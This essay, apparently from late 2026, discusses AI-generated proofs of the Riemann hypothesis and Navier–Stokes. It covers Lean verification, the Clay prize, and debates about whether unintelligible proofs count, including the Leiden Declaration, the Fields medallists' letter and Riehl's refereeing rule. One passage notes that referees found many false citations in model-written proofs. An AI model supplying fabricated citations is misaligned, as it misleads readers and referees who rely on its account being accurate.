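According to Root.cz, Rubinstein's analysis explains the basic argument in 15 steps, connecting the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One of the central ideas is to construct objects that are divisible by something large but cannot be very large. In a simple version of this conflict, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size has to be 0. In the proof, the conflict eventually gives estimates with the exponent 1/2, which is also the exponent in the √x of the error bound for primes.

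This outline is already more useful to a mathematician than knowing that the code compiles. A reader can ask why these objects are so divisible, what limits their size, and whether the same conflict arises in other problems. But an outline can be misleading, so somebody has to confirm that it describes what the proof does.

Others have tried to write out the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language. The rh-lean-roadmap project published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a 1,155-page version. Readers can follow both step by step and trace the arguments back to the Lean code. But Lean checked only the code, not these explanations. Models wrote much of the text, and as of the end of November no independent person had reviewed either version in full.

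On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. An independent check the next day found that the code compiles but relies on three axioms beyond the standard ones, which are meant to express theorems from the literature. The extension is not fully established until someone confirms that the axioms match those theorems. Even if it holds up, it won't show that people understand the method, because a model can extend a method that no person understands.

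James Maynard of Oxford was still saying in December that nobody fully understood the proof. It is too early to conclude that people cannot understand it. Experts took about seven weeks to grasp the main ideas of the Navier–Stokes proof, even though they had a paper from the first day. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had a readable Lean version after five days and only partial or unreviewed explanations after ten days.

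### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the solution has to appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have to pass after publication, and the mathematical community has to generally accept it. A personal website presumably does not qualify, in which case the two years have not begun and the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028.

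According to Understanding AI, hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a separate draft proof of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo said the manuscript was incomplete, and Datta reports that he released it despite gaps in the logic.

The institute's president, Martin Bridson, described the announcement of Alpöge's result as "of historic significance" and expected that understanding the result would take time. He told the BBC that the prize's rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", and in December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

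## Whether a proof nobody understands is enough

By the end of November 2026, mathematicians had very good reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis but almost no idea why it is true. Whether that is enough depends on what a proof is for, which mathematicians and philosophers debated long before language models could write proofs.

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, rather than by following a chain of formal steps. An author shows the proof to colleagues, who look for holes, retell it in their own words, simplify it and use it in their own work. Mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem that survives this. The three opposed the idea of using formal proofs to show that computer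 programs are correct, because such proofs would be so long and tedious that nobody would read or discuss them, and they would never go through this process.

One good reply to part of this argument is that people can scrutinize the checker instead of the proof. When Kumar and others fooled Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, its developers fixed it and promised more independent checkers. Other mathematicians also put Mathlib's definition of the zeta function through a kind of social process by reviewing it and proving theorems with it. But colleagues who retell and simplify a proof also learn what else its idea can be used for, which they don't learn by testing the kernel.

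### Understanding as the aim

The mathematician William Thurston put understanding first. He opened his best-known essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems, as Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Thurston also describes in the essay how correct proofs can harm a field. In the 1970s he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that mathematicians began advising others to avoid the subject. Within a few years many had left. Thurston did not think the subject was exhausted. He partly blamed his own papers, which did little to explain the thinking behind the results. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought.

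Bessis agrees with Thurston and explains why mathematicians have rewarded theorems anyway. It is hard to judge how good a new concept is, but easy to recognize the solution of a famous problem. Until recently, hardly anyone could solve such a problem without a new concept, so theorems were a good proxy for understanding. Bessis is known for proving a conjecture about reflection groups, but he thinks his better work was two definitions, one of them the key to that proof, in a preprint he never submitted to a journal.

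The proxy fails if a model can solve the problem without finding such a concept. Bessis argues that an unintelligible proof, even a correct one, adds nothing to the mathematics people build on, though it may still be useful. He thinks spending $10 billion on computing to study the equations of plasma would be rational if it sped up the design of fusion reactors, even if understanding had to wait a century or two. He would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis.

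The proofs of 2026 only partly fit this account. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was badly written, but experts found an idea in it and put it to use within weeks. Rubinstein's outline suggests that something similar may happen with the Riemann hypothesis. So a model may find a valuable idea without making it easy to see.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers objects to putting understanding above problem-solving. The letter, from 25 Fields medallists, called problem-solving a tool for reaching the main goal, conceptual understanding. Gowers describes a spectrum, from mathematicians who solve problems because they want to understand things to those who seek understanding because they want to solve problems. He does not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

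But Gowers agrees that people learn from attempting a problem, even if they fail. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the differences between cubes:

- The cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64, 125.
- Their differences are 7, 19, 37, 61.
- The differences of those are 12, 18, 24.
- The next differences are 6, 6.

He discovered that nth powers always lead to a constant row of n! (3! = 6 for cubes). This did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he later met it in class. Reading a finished proof, even a clear one, would not have given him the same experience.

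### Believing a proof without reading it

In an online discussion, Kevin Buzzard said he does not trust mathematics written by a language model unless it is formalized. This is a stricter standard than mathematicians usually apply to each other, although Buzzard also said the literature has gaps and errors because humans write it. Timothy Chow asked in the same discussion why the origin of an argument should matter if someone has vetted it properly.

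Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, replied that there is more evidence for a human proof than appears on the page. Authors can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even if the written proof has a mistake. In a parallel discussion (Blanchard 2025, *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*), Matteo Capucci added that mathematicians train for years and stake their reputations on what they publish. These are good reasons to check a model's prose more carefully than a person's, especially after First Proof's referees found so many false citations. They don't show that Lean is the only acceptable check, since those referees also confirmed that some prose proofs were correct.

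Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes claims that Lean has verified, but he writes on Proofs and Prompts that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". He agrees with Descartes that one should accept nothing until entirely convinced of it, so he doesn't think he knows OpenAI's results until he has studied them himself.

Friedman borrows an example from Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a third point, and will be convinced when they fail. Lean could instead check a calculation. Substituting the line's equation into the circle's gives a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. A person who heard only that Lean had accepted this calculation would know that the claim was true, but not why.

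But mathematicians appeal to authority all the time. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that they routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. If Friedman's standard rules out knowledge of Lean-verified theorems, it also rules out knowledge of most published ones. A sceptic with a suitable computer can at least repeat the Lean check. Friedman's argument is therefore a weak reason to doubt the theorem, though it is a good reason to study the proof.

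### The argument that proofs must be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and deny that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can check it alone.
2. A proof can do this only if it is intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on.
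3. Nobody can yet grasp the ideas in the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis.
4. So the code is not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first two have trouble with older proofs that mathematicians accept. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 roughly as follows:

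1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. This map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries.
3. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that a four-colouring of some smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole map.
4. The smaller map does have a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest map without one. So the original has one too, which is a contradiction.

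Nobody could realistically do all of step 3 by hand. The same problem arose with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, which he announced in 1998. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, 12 referees reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2005.

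If "in principle" means that a person could really carry out the check, both of these proofs fail the first premise. If it allows unlimited time and patience, a person could also check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis by hand, one small step at a time. Either way, the ability to check a proof alone does not distinguish the Riemann hypothesis from the older cases. What does distinguish it is whether people understand the plan:

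| Proof | Can experts explain the overall plan? | Could one person realistically check every step unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Yes | No |
| Kepler conjecture | Yes | No |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Yes | No |
| Riemann hypothesis (late November 2026) | Only in a partial, unreviewed outline | No |

In *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, Justin Clarke-Doane defends computer-assisted proofs on similar grounds. Frank Bonsall objected that nobody can personally understand an argument if part of it is "hidden away in a box". Clarke-Doane replies that understanding comes in degrees. Mathematicians can explain the Kepler proof in ordinary language and vet it in the everyday sense, even if they can't survey every case. Thomas Tymoczko objected that computers are physical objects and can fail, and Clarke-Doane replies that mathematics is fallible too.

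De Toffoli and Duede could therefore still count the four-colour theorem as proved if they required only that people understand the plan of the proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, they would also have to allow understanding of the proof to be divided among specialists, because no one has absorbed all of its thousands of pages. They already accept that mathematicians must trust each other outside their own areas.

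But this version of the argument supports only the conclusion that the Riemann code is not yet an intelligible proof. If people come to understand it in 2027 without any change to the code, it makes more sense to say that they had a proof all along than that the code became one that year. Thurston took a similar view of the four-colour theorem. He wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof, and reflected a desire to understand it as well.

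### Verifying first and explaining later

Nguyen thinks a verified result is worth having even before anyone can explain it. He writes on Proofs and Prompts that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret a model's proof, but that this also forces them to decide what is worth understanding. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and compares mathematics with navigation. Finding a ship's longitude used to be a major scientific challenge, but GPS now does it for people with no expertise, and nobody misses the old difficulty.

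The comparison works well for people who only want to use a result, such as mathematicians whose papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. It works less well for people who study primes to understand them, because they are more like someone who wants to know how GPS works.

Nguyen's view also depends on somebody explaining the proof later. Bessis gives a reason from his own experience to doubt that anyone will. He once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of his last slide at a conference, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to do so. He believes that Math, Inc. did the same to the people working on sphere packing, because cleaning up a proof that somebody else finished first earns little credit.

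So far, mathematicians have been eager to explain the most famous results. Lei and Ren rewrote the Navier–Stokes proof within weeks, and volunteers started on the Riemann code almost at once. Fame surely helped, and there is much less reason to expect the same effort for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Instead of relying on volunteers, a company that releases a proof could pay for the explanation itself, as Anthropic did in part with its rewritten Riemann code.

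### What counts as a "proof"

Part of this disagreement is about what "proof" means. Clarke-Doane distinguishes "Platonic" proofs, which show why a claim must be true, from "Aristotelian" proofs, which a computer could check without using the meaning of the symbols. The Riemann code is clearly a proof in the Aristotelian sense, and it fits Hilbert's definition much better than an ordinary journal article does. Nesterov compares this to software, where people call a chess-playing neural network a program even though nobody can say what insight it uses to win.

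Mathematicians treat formal proof as a limit on what anyone can prove. Clarke-Doane's example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, allow no formal proof of this claim or its negation. Strictly speaking, this result is only about formal proofs, but mathematicians generally conclude that looking for an ordinary proof from those axioms would also be a waste of time. It is therefore hard to maintain that an argument can be a valid proof if no formal version of it exists. It is more debatable whether the existence of a formal proof is enough.

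Agreeing on what counts as a proof would not determine what journals should publish or what universities should reward. Someone could call the Riemann code a proof but want a journal to reject it until a person can explain it, or deny that it is a proof but let authors cite the theorem as established. Clarke-Doane thinks it is more interesting to ask which arguments mathematicians ought to accept than which ones fit the inherited meaning of "proof". The proposals below mostly address what mathematicians ought to accept.

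### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out on 2 June, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements. It grew out of a conference with about 60 participants, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration describes proofs as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why a result is true. Its recommendations that bear most directly on model-written proofs are:

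- Authors should disclose the tools and computing resources they used.
- Human authors should take sole responsibility for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness of the citations, and credit should not go to automated systems.
- Authors should make papers easier to review by giving precise references and, where feasible and appropriate, formal proofs.
- Mathematical organizations should insist that results still appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role.
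- Those organizations could also require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce, and formal verification where appropriate.

OpenAI's October release clearly conflicts with the recommendation on authorship, since the company listed itself as the author of every manuscript. Alpöge put his name on the Riemann proof and supplied the formal verification, but he released it on his own website without a human description of the whole argument. The declaration also does not present formalization as a complete solution, because someone can make a mistake when translating a concept into code.

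The recommendations aren't binding, and AI companies have reasons to ignore them. Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, told Scientific American that companies often keep key details private because of commercial interests. For instance, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's Olympiad results in 2024, but a peer-reviewed account of its methods appeared more than a year later.

Some supporters of the declaration set stricter limits on AI in their own work. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze as saying that he develops his ideas without AI and generally avoids reading text written by it. If many experts do the same, developers will have trouble finding referees for model-written papers, however good the writing becomes.

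Binding rules are harder to find. The declaration says that many journals and publishers have guidelines on disclosing the use of tools. Disclosure tells readers how an author produced a proof, but these guidelines don't require the proof to be clear. Chow mentioned in 2025 that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, had restricted review articles and position papers in its computer science section because models made them too easy to write. He noted that proof assistants can't help much with such papers, presumably because the papers rarely have a theorem to check.

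### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published the letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), the letter says that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned", and that gaining insight takes time and human interaction.

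The letter's argument resembles Bessis's. According to Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, the signatories write that solving a famous problem used to be a clear sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied at length. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They are criticizing how companies choose and announce problems, and a mathematician could agree with them without doubting any of the proofs.

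M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but finds the letter disappointing. He points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of papers and results. He argues that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to push for changes in what the profession rewards. One such change would be to give more credit for a good explanation of somebody else's proof, which would also address Bessis's worry that nobody has a reason to write up a theorem others have already claimed.

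### Riehl's proposal

Riehl has proposed a much more specific rule, which was on the slide that Lean users debated in November 2025. As Clarke-Doane quotes it, a mathematical text generated by a machine should count as a proof only if it meets these conditions:

- It includes a natural-language text and a formalization of all the definitions, theorems and proofs.
- The proof assistant accepts the formalization.
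- Expert human referees have vetted both the text and the formalization.

Riehl intended this standard as protection against "vibe proving", using models to produce plausible mathematics that nobody has checked. She acknowledged that it is deliberately higher than the standard for human proofs. Terence Tao also saw it as a way to preserve insight. People who look for a proof learn from failed attempts, and some of what they learn shapes how they write. A model's proof can pass every test without giving readers that insight.

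Chow thought the proposal was on the right track but doubted that anyone could separate human proofs from machine-generated ones. He had served on a committee that gave a prize to a proof that relied on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program. The proof was neither entirely human nor entirely AI-generated, and he asked whether the proposed rule would have disqualified it. He also warned that many authors would lie about using a model if admitting it meant months of work in Lean. Jason Rute had already met someone with a doctorate in mathematics who hid that a model had supplied a key idea for his thesis.

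Rute also asked about authors who fully understand a proof that a model found. Riehl accepted that ordinary prose might be enough for a simple lemma. She and Tao liked a hybrid approach for longer proofs, formalizing only the most delicate part and justifying the rest in the usual way. A reader would need to know exactly which results the Lean code assumes, as the early formalization of the unit distance counterexample showed.

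A correct proof can also be uninteresting. In Peva Blanchard's discussion, Kevin Carlson argued that models would soon make correctness easy to check, but that importance would be much harder to judge. Blanchard replied that the rule already calls for human referees to vet the whole package, and took this to include its relevance. John Baez later warned that if universities or journals start to value formalized proofs highly, people will produce many rigorous proofs of boring results.

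Since that debate, Lean proofs have become much faster to produce. Anthropic's model formalized the Hopf algebra counterexample in four hours, so the months of work that Chow feared are no longer a good general objection. The rule would still exclude the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released without a full written version, and the many OpenAI manuscripts that lack code. The Navier–Stokes result has both a full written version and code, but referees would still need to vet them.

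Human refereeing is now the part of the proposal that takes the most work. In 2025 Eric Vergo, who describes himself as barely a mathematician, used a model to produce more than 3,000 lines of working Lean code in about 100 hours, and he could not tell whether the code proved what he intended. He asked whether the Lean community could handle ten such submissions a day, or a thousand. Even if OpenAI supplied all the missing Lean code for its October release, Riehl's rule would still require experts to vet 722 papers and the code for each.
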